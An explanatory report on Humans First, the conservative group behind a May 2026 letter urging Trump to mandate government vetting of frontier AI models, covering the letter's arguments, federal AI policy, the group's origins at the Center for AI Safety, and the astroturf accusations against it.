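# Humans First and the conservative signatories of the May 2026 letter on vetting frontier AI

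## What did the letter ask Trump to do, and what were the rules at the time?

In May 2026 more than 60 supporters of President Donald Trump signed an open letter asking him to require government testing and approval of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models before companies release them. The letter came from MAGA ("Make America Great Again"), the political movement around Trump. Its best-known signatories were Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term who now hosts the podcast *War Room*, and the conservative activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. Kremer chairs Humans First, the group that organised the letter. *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner, reports that Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on severe AI risks, and relaunched as a conservative organisation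 in April 2026.

The letter was about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Humans First sent the letter to the White House on Friday 15 May, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, the only report that gives the date it was sent. Axios' *Scoop* made the letter public on Monday 18 May, and Axios (2026) repeated the news in that day's AI newsletter.

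### The threats and the request

The signatories wrote that AI "now extends far beyond simple chatbots used for homework help or internet searches", in a passage that Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes at length. They feared that companies could endanger cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, the financial system, elections, biosecurity and the armed forces by deploying frontier systems recklessly. They argued that some of this is already happening. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* summarises their examples as sophisticated cyberattacks, targeted disinformation and automated fraud, and reports their warning that the next generation of models will bring dangers on a different scale.

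The letter's case rests partly on present misuse and partly on a forecast. It doesn't separate the two when it says the most powerful systems "can now, or soon will be able to" help people design bioweapons, break into infrastructure or manipulate markets. Testers can check what a model does today, but they can only predict what its successor will do. A reader who doubts the forecast could accept everything the letter says about present-day fraud and still see no need for federal vetting.

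WCBM reported that the signatories also expressed concern for children, workers and the American "way of life". A pre-release test for bioweapon knowledge or hacking skill would do little for a worker whose employer replaces them with software. Bannon has warned about job losses for more than a year, but the letter's remedy addresses security dangers much better than job losses.

The signatories cited as precedents nuclear materials, which governments restrict, and aircraft, which governments certify. They wrote that frontier AI deserves "the same seriousness and care", according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). The comparison supports the principle that a private firm may need permission before it exposes the public to a serious hazard, but it is less helpful on method. Aircraft makers work towards published airworthiness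 standards informed by decades of accident investigation, and the signatories pointed to no counterpart for AI. Nuclear regulation goes further than aviation regulation by limiting who may hold the material at all. That limit is more relevant to a worry quoted in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump*, that companies might use dangerous systems they have not released.

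The signatories also objected to the power of AI companies. America did not become great, they wrote, by letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public "without safeguards or accountability". They named nobody, but The Daily Beast took the target to be executives such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No private corporation should have unilateral authority" to deploy technology that could affect national security so deeply, the signatories wrote, and the public "cannot trust these companies to police themselves". This argument is partly independent of the list of threats. Someone who thinks the bioweapon fears are exaggerated may still object to a few executives deciding alone what risks everyone else will bear. An obvious reply is that the staff of a federal testing agency are unelected too, though they do answer to an elected president.

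According to The Decoder, the signatories accused certain AI companies of publicly discussing sales of their best models to foreign countries whose values differ from America's. This accusation has less support than the others because the article only paraphrases it and gives no company, country or date. It remains an allegation. Vetting before release would address such sales only indirectly, since a model could pass every safety test and still be sold to a hostile buyer. Export controls address that problem more directly.

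The signatories asked Trump for an executive order, which is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The order would require "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems" before deployment. They presented the request as loyal, praising Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" and agreeing that America should lead the world in AI. They also wrote that they supported "proposed policies" of this kind, which suggests that they meant to strengthen one side of a debate already under way in the White House. The request covered only frontier systems that could be dangerous, though The Daily Beast described it as covering all AI models.

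### Federal policy in May 2026

SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* noted that no federal rule at the time required companies to get approval before releasing an AI product to consumers. The Trump administration had chosen not to regulate heavily. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Trump then signed orders to speed up the construction of data centres and promote exports of American AI. The White House wanted partly to keep its lead over China and partly to support economic growth. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quoted Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, as saying that the AI economy was moving much faster than the dot-com economy of the 1990s.

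In December 2025, after some states had begun to write their own AI laws, Trump issued an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It aimed at preemption, meaning a federal measure that overrides or blocks state laws. The order reads, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". SAN described it as prohibiting state AI regulation, but a president can't do that by order. Striking down a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order called on Congress to set a federal framework, as Mahmood (2025) noted in *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. Officials also considered ways to pressure states in the meantime. According to Word FM's *Trump Drafting Executive Order that Could Block State AI Laws*, an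 earlier draft of the order would have created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and let the Commerce Department withhold certain broadband funds from states with offending laws.

Rocco writes in *50+ GOP Lawmakers Urge Trump to Allow States to Lead* that more than 50 Republican state lawmakers asked Trump to stop obstructing state AI bills after reports that the White House had worked against Republican-backed ones in Utah and Florida. They wanted Washington to leave room for state rules, whereas Bannon and the other signatories of the Humans First letter wanted a strict new federal rule.

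The federal government already tested some frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and had more recently added Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Under the newer agreements, companies give the government early access to their most advanced models for national security reviews.

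This arrangement came under strain in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's model Mythos could find software security flaws that human hackers miss, and the company let only selected companies, organisations and governments use it. The limited release alarmed officials who had dismissed talk of AI safety a year earlier. The administration had recently designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Gizmodo called the designation the administration's only significant action against an AI company. It concerned military uses and did not address whether a model was safe to sell.

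By mid-May, federal AI policy was changing, but in no settled direction. Trump had just told reporters that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Axios reported that the White House was considering several ways to tighten AI regulation. One of them, according to The Daily Beast, was an order to block the release of models that the government judged unsafe. Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, told WCBM that national AI policy had been a "bit wishy-washy" and that he saw no fully consistent federal strategy.

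### Testing is not approval

Government approval of AI models is a much more contentious demand than mandatory testing. According to Axios, even the officials who wanted the government to test models had backed away from the idea that it should approve them. The signatories wanted both, which put them at odds with their likeliest allies in the administration. "We must have mandatory testing and government approval", Bannon told the site.

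In May 2026, testing was voluntary. If a company trained a model that could walk an amateur through an attack on a power grid, it could choose whether to show the model to CAISI. If CAISI examined the model and found the dangerous skill, it could tell the company, which would then decide what to do. Trump's order of 2 June also let companies "retain the choice of whether to participate", according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

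Under mandatory testing, a company has to hand over its model, and the government learns about the grid attack before the public does. But the company can still release the model. Officials could try persuasion, publicity or financial pressure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI rules, proposed requiring companies to pass a review to qualify for government contracts, the Miami Herald reported. A firm that earns most of its income from consumers might accept losing those contracts and release the model anyway.

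Mandatory approval makes it unlawful to release a model until an official approves it. This is also stricter than the blocking order that the White House was reportedly considering, because if officials only have the power to block, a company can release a model that they never examined.

Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on which suspicion of AI companies one finds more convincing. The signatories assumed that the companies will not restrain themselves. If so, testing alone achieves little, because the findings go to the same companies whose judgment is in doubt. Vance suggested in Paris that AI companies asking for regulation might instead be trying to crush future competitors. Licensing does tend to favour firms that can pay for lawyers and absorb delays. This objection is weaker against a rule confined to frontier models, because a start-up that cannot afford compliance staff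 is unlikely to be training one. It becomes stronger if the definition of a frontier model is widened to include less advanced systems.

### What the signatories left open

In the passages that news outlets quoted, the signatories did not explain how approval would work. Nobody would expect draft regulations from an open letter, but those details would determine whether approval meant a short technical check or a veto over an entire industry.

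The letter sets no threshold for "potentially dangerous frontier AI systems", whether in computing power, test scores or training cost. "Potentially dangerous" is also partly circular, because the purpose of the test is to find out whether a model is dangerous. The letter also leaves unclear when a system counts as deployed. If the signatories meant to cover models that "the companies themselves" use, the review would have to come before a company used a new model in its own research, possibly months before any customer saw it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), sent to the White House earlier in May, explicitly listed "high impact internal deployment" among the areas for possible review, along with AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

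The same group wanted the administration to rely on CAISI's expertise and record of past evaluations to review models until Congress could set up a dedicated agency. The signatories apparently named no agency. They also left unclear what legal authority the order would rest on, which may be the largest gap. A president can direct CAISI to test models, but generally needs authority from a statute to force a private company to hold back a product. Any later president could also revoke the order.

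The signatories warned of "unacceptably high levels of risk" without suggesting what level would be acceptable or who should bear the burden of proof. Almost any capable model can give a hacker some help, so a reviewer would have to decide how much help beyond what existing tools provide is too much, and whether a company's safeguards against misuse count in its favour.

The speed of a review may matter to companies as much as the standard it applies. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework under which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it, and a developer may ship if CAISI misses its deadline. The requirement therefore binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Under an approval rule with no deadline, a short-staffed agency would hold back safe models along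 with dangerous ones, and the White House feared such delays in its race with China. The institute counted roughly five frontier labs, few enough that it thought a government-run assessment could be faster than building a network of private assessors from scratch.

A refused company would also want to know whether it could retrain the model and resubmit it, release a weaker version, or challenge the decision in court. In court, the government might have to defend its decision without disclosing how the model helps build a weapon.

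## What is Humans First, and how did it become a conservative group?

Humans First was about four months old when it sent the letter to Trump. It was a nonpartisan group with a progressive wing and a conservative wing until its relaunch in April.

### Origins at the Center for AI Safety

Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who covered technology for Bannon's *War Room*, was already summing up his views on AI as "Humans First" in May 2025. Around that time he began thinking about how to organise people like the show's MAGA audience alongside disaffected liberals, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the most detailed account of the group's history. Many people in the AI safety movement fear that AI will bring collective ruin. Allen was never convinced of this, but he thought their warnings could support a popular movement even if they were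 exaggerated.

That year Allen met Oliver Zhang, managing director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and Dan Hendrycks, its executive director. He says they began talking about creating Humans First in the summer. CAIS did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, so Allen is the only source for the date. In January 2026 Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, a special projects associate at CAIS, incorporated an organisation in California that would become Humans First. CAIS incubated the group and gave it an initial loan, as one of its organisers acknowledged in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

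CAIS planned a conservative half of the group before it found anyone to run it. Steinhauser, who leads another AI safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that members of CAIS had asked him and others for names. At the start of the year he recommended Kremer, whom he knew as a fellow Tea Party organiser. She had already met Allen in December. Humans First added that Tom Gaitens, now one of its advisers, helped recruit Kremer. Two of the letter's best-known signatories were therefore connected through Humans First months before they signed it.

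The group applied to become a 501(c)(3), the usual legal form of an American charity, according to the independent news site Spitfire News. Such a charity may do only limited lobbying and may not campaign for or against candidates. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel in The Dossier, reports that Zhang and Agarwal incorporated a companion lobbying body two months after the first organisation. These limits probably explain why they did so. The law allows a charity to be openly conservative, so the group's later change of identity did not in itself require a new legal form.

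Humans First began posting on social media at the end of February, when it shared a TIME article that profiled Allen, and launched publicly in March. Allen had left *War Room* after five years to help start Humans First. The Dossier reported that the group first called him a co-founder and later a senior fellow. Kremer directed the conservative coalition. Her counterpart on the left was Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate advocate who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Jeremy Ornstein, formerly a key organiser in the anti-Trump climate group Sunrise Movement, worked on strategy.

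### Town halls and a pledge on donations

The new group started with a tour. It had held nine town halls in March by the time it reached New York, including four in Florida cities in the first week of the month. Allen promoted the tour on *War Room* and promised that "very notable figures" would join him on the steps of the state capitol in Tallahassee. They included Kremer and Alice Rothbauer, the vice chairman of the Republican Party of Sarasota County, whom Humans First had made its Florida director.

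The New York meeting took place in a church hall on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Spitfire News estimated the audience at more than 50, and NBC News at close to 75. NBC News described a crowd ranging from MAGA conservatives to progressive environmentalists, while Spitfire News reported that it seemed to lean liberal. All three organisers who spoke had a background on the left. Allen, who had voted for Trump, sat in a back corner and did not speak.

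Republicans fronted the Humans First event in Tallahassee, and progressives fronted the one in Manhattan. In these two places, at least, the group seems to have sent each wing to its own territory more than it mixed them. That is a sensible way to run a coalition, since people may give more weight to a warning about AI from someone on their own side. It also means the group had tested cooperation between left and right less than its nonpartisan label suggested.

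The audience in New York had practical worries. An engineering student feared that AI would take entry-level jobs, and a therapist described patients who took their dilemmas to flattering chatbots. Others asked about electricity prices. Nearly everyone raised a hand when an organiser asked who was concerned about mass surveillance. The organisers also suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone, a fear much closer to CAIS's own work. McCoy told the audience that he had talked with people he disagreed with politically, and that they could fight over other issues as long as it was "not under the tyranny of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

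The group's main campaign asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from "Big AI". The term covered 11 named companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir and X, and anyone who had invested more than $150 million in them. That threshold included large venture capitalists but not small shareholders.

Humans First chose the New York venue because it lay in a congressional district where AI companies were spending millions to defeat Alex Bores, a candidate who wanted to regulate them. That spending also shows a weakness in the pledge. Super PACs are campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, so a candidate who refuses donations can't stop them from buying advertisements against an opponent. Activists could still use the pledge to shame politicians who take money directly, and it gave activists on both sides something to ask of their own party.

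### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

In Florida the group campaigned for the AI Bill of Rights, a state bill that Republican Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed. It mainly concerned consumers and children. Minors would have needed a parent's consent to hold an account with a companion chatbot, a program that imitates an emotional relationship, and consenting parents would have received controls over the account. Chatbot operators would have had to tell users at the start of a conversation and then at least once an hour that they were not talking to a human.

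Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several further measures:

- AI companies could not sell or disclose users' personal information unless they removed identifying details or federal law allowed it.
- Nobody could use an AI-generated likeness of a person commercially without that person's consent.
- Schools could not give pupils AI teaching tools before sixth grade, except under staff supervision, for translation or to help pupils with disabilities.
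- Public bodies would face limits on buying AI from firms with ties to the government of a "foreign country of concern".

A company that broke the rules would have had 45 days to fix the violation. After that, or sooner if the attorney general considered it serious enough, the company could have faced fines of $50,000, according to Caputo (2026) in *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*. A platform that recklessly gave a minor access without consent could also have owed that child up to $10,000.

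None of these measures required anyone to test a frontier model. A developer could have complied with the Florida bill and still released a system that helped people design bioweapons. When Humans First asked Trump for pre-release vetting in May, it was seeking a different kind of regulation, aimed at security threats, though Kremer continued to talk about children and chatbots.

The bill passed two Senate committees without a dissenting vote and the full chamber by 35 to 2 on 4 March, according to the official history in the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026). The House never voted on it, and it died there on 13 March, along with a similar House bill that had not got out of its subcommittee.

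Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the House, said that AI was a matter for the federal government. Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026) reported that he cited the White House's position alongside his own chamber's. Trump's officials had contacted Perez to discourage the bill, according to Caputo. Kremer, a founder of Women for Trump, led a group from Humans First to Perez's office to demand that he pass it. She was working against the Trump White House on AI two months before she asked the president to change course.

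It is hard to tell how much of the defeat was about AI. Caputo notes that the House under Perez opposed most of DeSantis's ideas, so the bill might have struggled whatever its subject. Opponents also feared that the bill would lead to age checks and digital IDs for everyone, because a platform that must keep out children without parental consent has to find out which users are children. Spitfire News pointed out that Humans First was encouraging an audience worried about mass surveillance to support a law that might require more of it.

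DeSantis tried again in a special session at the end of April. The Senate passed a refiled version 37 to 1 on 28 April, according to Costeines (2026) in *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*. Perez announced the same day that the House would not take it up. This time he gave a procedural reason, saying that nobody had filed a bill before the session began, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*.

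### Why the coalition split

The Washington Examiner reported that, exactly a month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy". Kremer became its chair. In the press release, she attacked the "Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" and said they now wanted to develop dangerous AI without limits.

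Kremer presents the change as a practical decision. She told the Washington Examiner that the joint organisation was a great idea in theory, but that the left and the right work differently and don't even share a vocabulary. She also told Transformer that an organiser can't accomplish much if her own supporters don't trust the people she works with. Her progressive colleagues disliked Trump, she had not wanted Harris to be president, and their followers would disagree about that too.

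Transformer gives more weight to attacks from the right, which it said seemed to have played a significant role in the change. Half an hour into the New York meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared Schachtel's essay accusing Humans First of being a front for effective altruists, members of a movement whose donors have funded much AI safety work. NBC News reported that Sacks's post received more than 21 million views, and that xAI's Elon Musk shared it and called the essay "troubling". Sacks and another critic, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, both had influence with Trump, who has tended to distrust groups friendly with Democrats.

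The attack account fits the timing, but it is a journalist's inference, and Transformer quotes nobody inside Humans First confirming it. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has been a large donor to CAIS. It isn't clear which way that connection would bias its account of the split.

The two explanations are compatible. Kremer argues that a movement needs the trust of its own side, and Sacks had just shown millions of people why conservatives might not trust Humans First. A group that hoped to influence Trump had good reason to part with a former Harris organiser, whether or not Kremer and McCoy could agree on vocabulary.

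Kremer was already addressing conservatives separately before the announcement. She compared the AI industry's influence over MAGA to the establishment's attempts to co-opt the Tea Party in an opinion article for The Washington Times (2026) on 8 April. She praised two Republican senators, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, for standing up to the industry, and did not mention her progressive partners. The article supports her claim that the two wings spoke different languages, but it doesn't establish why they split, because she published it after Sacks's attack.

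The left coalition was supposed to become an organisation of its own, but the split was still under way when Transformer reported on it that summer. Each half was to have its own executive director, according to a job advertisement and one unnamed source, but neither had announced one. McCoy had worked on the separation and then left. Transformer wrote that the new arrangement might differ little in practice from the old one, in which each coalition already spoke to its own supporters. But Humans First was hiring and organising on the conservative side, while the progressive side had lost its leader.

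Allen also left, because he aspired to belong to neither party and the organisation was now purely conservative. He joked to Transformer that nonpartisanship might be a pipe dream, but that he had "never been too shy about hitting the pipe". He had been using "Humans First" as a slogan before the group existed. Of the three people most closely identified with the launch, only Kremer remained.

### Staff and advisers

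After the change, Humans First took on six advisers and staff members, many of whom had worked in MAGA politics. Chris Barron, the communications adviser and spokesman, spoke for Trump's 2016 campaign in the media. Ken Mayo, a contractor who works on coalitions, directed field operations for Trump's campaign in the Florida primary. Gaitens, who had helped bring in Kremer, was a Trump delegate. Sarah Makin, another adviser, had the most government experience, having served as a senior adviser to the president and vice president in Trump's first term.

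Cathy Latham, the Texas state director, has the most contentious record. After the 2020 election, she signed alternate electoral ballots certifying that Trump had won Georgia, which Joe Biden had carried.

The five have the credentials of campaigners, and none of the backgrounds Transformer gives for them is in computer science or technology policy. That matters little for a group that mainly works to fill halls and press politicians, and their campaigning backgrounds make it difficult for critics to question their loyalty to Trump. But someone still has to work out what a vetting system for frontier models should test and who should run it, and the published accounts don't identify anyone at Humans First with that job.

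The new team also narrowed the group's appeal. Before a protest against a New Jersey data centre that July, some progressives emailed the local organiser to say they were worried about Humans First's conservative ties. She went ahead with the joint event, and most of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew little about the group beyond its name.

### "Pro-innovation" or "anti-AI"?

While it was nonpartisan, Humans First promised to put "the future of AI in the hands of everyday people". Ornstein told NBC News that the movement wanted to stand up to AI money in politics, hold the big companies accountable, and give the public more of AI's benefits and more control over the technology. By May the group's tagline was that technology should serve humans and not replace them. Its main opponent was still a small circle of rich companies and investors, but the group now spoke in the name of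 "America First".

Humans First states its aims more fully in *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, a web page for its campaign on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The page is at a preview address, which web developers use for drafts, so the wording on the finished site may differ. The group describes itself there as "pro-innovation" and "pro-community". It says that it does not support a national moratorium on data centres, and that every community should be able to fight for transparency, a fair deal and protection of its local resources. Its list of AI's risks begins with mass surveillance, job loss and dangers to children, and ends with national security and "existential risk", the chance that AI destroys humanity or its future.

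Reporters have often used the blunter label "anti-AI". Mickle (2026) called Humans First "a conservative anti-A.I. group" in the New York Times report *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*. Axios called Kremer and Steinhauser "conservative anti-AI activists".

"Anti-AI" is an inaccurate description of the group's formal positions. The Florida bill would have let adults use companion chatbots and let children use them with a parent's permission. The vetting that the group requested in May would apply only to the most powerful models, and a model that passed could go on sale. Humans First has not asked for a halt to AI development, unlike PauseAI, another organisation mentioned in Mickle's article.

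"Pro-innovation" is harder to accept at face value. All the group's main requests in its first months would have restricted AI companies or their political spending, and none would have helped anyone build a better product. The statement on data centres is also less moderate than it appears. The group opposes a national ban, but the web page presents the many projects that communities have stopped as victories. If enough towns refused, companies would have trouble building the computing capacity they want, even without a national ban. A supporter could reply that a town may reasonably refuse a data centre to protect its water or electricity supply without objecting to AI.

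In October, Gold (2026) used a third description in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, calling Humans First a "conservative AI safety group" that wants stronger guardrails. This label fits the group's policies better than "anti-AI", but it recalls the movement that created Humans First, a movement Kremer has tried to keep at a distance. She told Transformer that she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier.

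## Is Humans First a grassroots group or a front for the AI safety movement?

CAIS staff founded Humans First, and CAIS lent it money to start. Critics on the right go further and call the group astroturf, meaning that a hidden interest organises or funds what looks like spontaneous public support. The published evidence doesn't show CAIS or its donors directing Humans First since its conservative relaunch in April 2026, but the group has withheld financial details that would help establish whether they do.

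### Schachtel's charge

Jordan Schachtel made the case against the group in the essay for The Dossier that David Sacks shared in March. Schachtel argued that effective altruists want sweeping AI regulation but struggle to win over conservatives because their donors are progressives from the San Francisco Bay Area, so they needed an organisation that did not look like theirs. Zhang and Agarwal incorporated one without advertising that they worked at CAIS, and recruited Allen, whom Trump's supporters already trusted. He added that the group's website did not mention its founders, and that its early Instagram account consisted almost entirely of staff from organisations aligned with effective altruism.

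This could be true without any of the conservatives lying. Schachtel accepted that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may sincerely distrust AI after years of worrying about Silicon Valley's power. He wrote that the organisers "didn't build these views" but "harvested them".

Sacks called Humans First "a censorship power play" when he shared the essay, NBC News reported, and Elon Musk shared Sacks's post. The censorship charge is the weakest part of Schachtel's case. Schachtel argued that AI safety groups say "safety" when they mean control over what AI systems may say, and that their allies would write and enforce the rules. But the Florida bill that Humans First supported mainly concerned children's accounts and consumer protection, and the May letter asked Trump's own government to do the vetting. The worry does have some basis, since the signatories listed targeted disinformation among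 AI's dangers. Any approval system, whoever proposes it, carries the risk that an official who can refuse a model will use disinformation as an excuse to demand political changes to it.

Sacks had made a broader version of the charge before Humans First existed. In November 2025 he accused Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, of paying for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, according to Fortune (2025). He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China but 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he blamed "propaganda money" for the American result. Other differences between the two countries could explain the gap, including how freely people can criticise a technology their government promotes. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune that AI has enormous potential but also poses unprecedented risks, and that the organisation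 supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them.

Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the whole administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

### Did CAIS recruit conservatives to sell its ideas?

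Allen denied it. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," he told NBC News, and said any attempt to tell him what to say would fail. His record supports him. He had spent years on *War Room* attacking transhumanism, the belief that people can and should use technology to exceed their biological limits. He also left at the relaunch, which someone hired to vouch for the group would have had little reason to do.

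But Schachtel's charge doesn't depend on Allen being a puppet. CAIS looked for a conservative to lead the group's right wing and found Kremer with Steinhauser's help. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had been spun out of CAIS by the time she joined. That may be true on paper, because the group became a separate legal entity in January, but it was hardly independent in any other sense. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) quotes a Fox News Digital review of the incorporation records, which list CAIS staff as the group's initial employees.

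CAIS rejected the suggestion that effective altruism had led it to secretly seed the group with conservatives. "The less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better," it wrote on X. CAIS may well dislike the movement, but it accepted millions of dollars from one of the movement's main funders, and it didn't explain in its reply why its staff set up Humans First. Jason Hausenloy, CAIS's policy lead, told Transformer in a personal capacity that Humans First was aligned with CAIS's mission, and that neither organisation wanted "the elite" to make all the decisions about AI.

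Schachtel also pointed to the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, and wrote, citing The Verge, that its leader, Max Tegmark, invited Allen to a private meeting in Manhattan and then to a January 2026 conference in New Orleans. About 90 political and civic leaders met there to produce the "Pro-Human AI Declaration", which Bannon and Beck signed alongside the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the Progressive Democrats of America. The institute was open about its interest in such alliances. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

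AI safety advocates had a practical reason to want populist allies. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that everyday economic worries might be "the gateway" for getting existential risk onto the political agenda. It quoted Alexander McCoy, then head of Humans First's left wing, who said that people's more immediate worries didn't mean "they don't believe in Skynet".

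Someone who came to a Humans First meeting about electricity prices could reasonably suspect that the organisers hoped to interest them in human extinction. Still, political movements routinely recruit people through one grievance and introduce them to others. It would have been deceptive to hide the larger aim, but the organisers in New York talked about extinction from the stage.

They were less forthcoming about their sponsor. When a reporter for Spitfire News asked at that meeting where the money came from, an organiser said that CAIS had incubated the group but that it had since become independent. Jeremy Ornstein told NBC News much the same. These answers count against a secret operation, although Schachtel had already published the connection and both organisers were responding to journalists. If Schachtel described the group's website correctly, visitors would not have learned of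 the connection there.

Schachtel saw the April relaunch as further proof. An authentic movement can't change its ideology, Schachtel wrote in a passage that the Washington Examiner quoted, "but you can change the wrapper on a product". The group's descriptions of itself fit this rather well. It called itself a "nonpartisan social movement" in March and a "conservative social movement" by July, with almost exactly the same stated purpose.

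But the relaunch also put Kremer in charge, and Allen and McCoy left. Gold reported that the platform the group published in October included visa restrictions, which AI safety organisations don't usually demand. This would be an odd policy for CAIS to choose if it still controlled Humans First.

### The loan and Moskovitz's money

Ornstein described the start-up money as an "initial loan", which the group would repay once it had raised donations from people who cared about "safe and beneficial AI". In August 2026 Kremer told Transformer that Humans First had not repaid the loan. She planned to speed up fundraising and pay it back over the following months. She declined to say how large the loan was, and the group did not answer when asked whether it had other funders.

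How independent Humans First can be from CAIS depends heavily on the size of the loan, and also on its terms. Fifty thousand dollars would pay for a tour of church halls and some travel, while several million would pay for a national staff and make it hard for the group to risk offending CAIS. If CAIS asks for repayment on a fixed date, Kremer will have to find her own donors, but CAIS could also turn the loan into a gift by quietly forgiving it.

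Tax records may eventually help answer the question. A charity that formed in January 2026 and keeps calendar-year accounts has until May 2027 to file its first annual return, and it can ask for more time. The return should show what the group owes, although the public copy normally omits donors' names. The group could end the argument sooner by publishing the loan agreement.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic, backs Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded CAIS. Transformer reported that Open Philanthropy gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Schachtel put the total at more than $12 million without giving dates.

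Kremer rejected the connection to Moskovitz. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Washington Examiner. "I don't know who he is." Both statements can be true even though Humans First owes money to CAIS, which has taken money from Moskovitz. Kremer denied a direct gift, but Schachtel, according to Transformer, alleges that Moskovitz funded the group indirectly.

She also said that Moskovitz had not donated to CAIS for several years. Transformer's figure can't settle this, because it is a running total as of early 2024 and doesn't show whether the grants stopped then. Even if she is right, CAIS could have made the loan with money left from his earlier grants, but it could also have used another donor's money. It is reasonable to infer that Moskovitz funded Humans First indirectly, but nobody has traced his money to the group.

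The Washington Examiner's account of the funding is ambiguous. It says that Humans First grew out of a CAIS project, and then that "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy. If "its" refers to Humans First, the newspaper is alleging a direct grant, which Kremer denies a few paragraphs later and which doesn't match the loan Ornstein described. If "its" refers to CAIS or the project, the sentence adds nothing to what was already known about the funding.

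Schachtel has also called the group hypocritical for taking Moskovitz's money indirectly while Kremer complains about censorship by companies like Meta, which owns Facebook. This criticism is weak because Moskovitz left Facebook in 2008, long before it suspended Trump's account in 2021. His investment in Anthropic is more relevant. Some conservatives suspect AI safety groups of serving Anthropic, which presents itself as the cautious AI company and might gain from rules that slow its rivals. Yet Humans First asked politicians to refuse donations from Anthropic and other companies. That would be a strange request from a front for Anthropic's investors, unless the investors were willing to give up political influence to keep the front convincing.

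Some critics hold nearly the opposite theory. Spitfire News cited an earlier POLITICO report in which critics called CAIS and similar groups a "smokescreen" for the biggest AI companies, which could use talk of extinction to get the policies they wanted. CAIS disputed that as well.

### Software, billions and photographs

More accusations followed the relaunch. In June, Parker Thayer, an investigator at the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog that studies nonprofits, noticed from the group's privacy policy that it used Action Network. The platform markets itself as a tool for building "progressive" political power. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the finding "concerning". Berrien argued in a Daily Wire article, *Fake MAGA?*, that a genuinely right-leaning organisation would be unlikely to choose Action Network or qualify for it.

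Thayer's finding is embarrassing for Humans First, but it doesn't show who controls the group. The group had a progressive wing before the split, so it could easily have signed up for progressive software in its first weeks and kept it afterward. Neither Berrien nor Transformer reports when the group began using the platform, or any explanation from Humans First.

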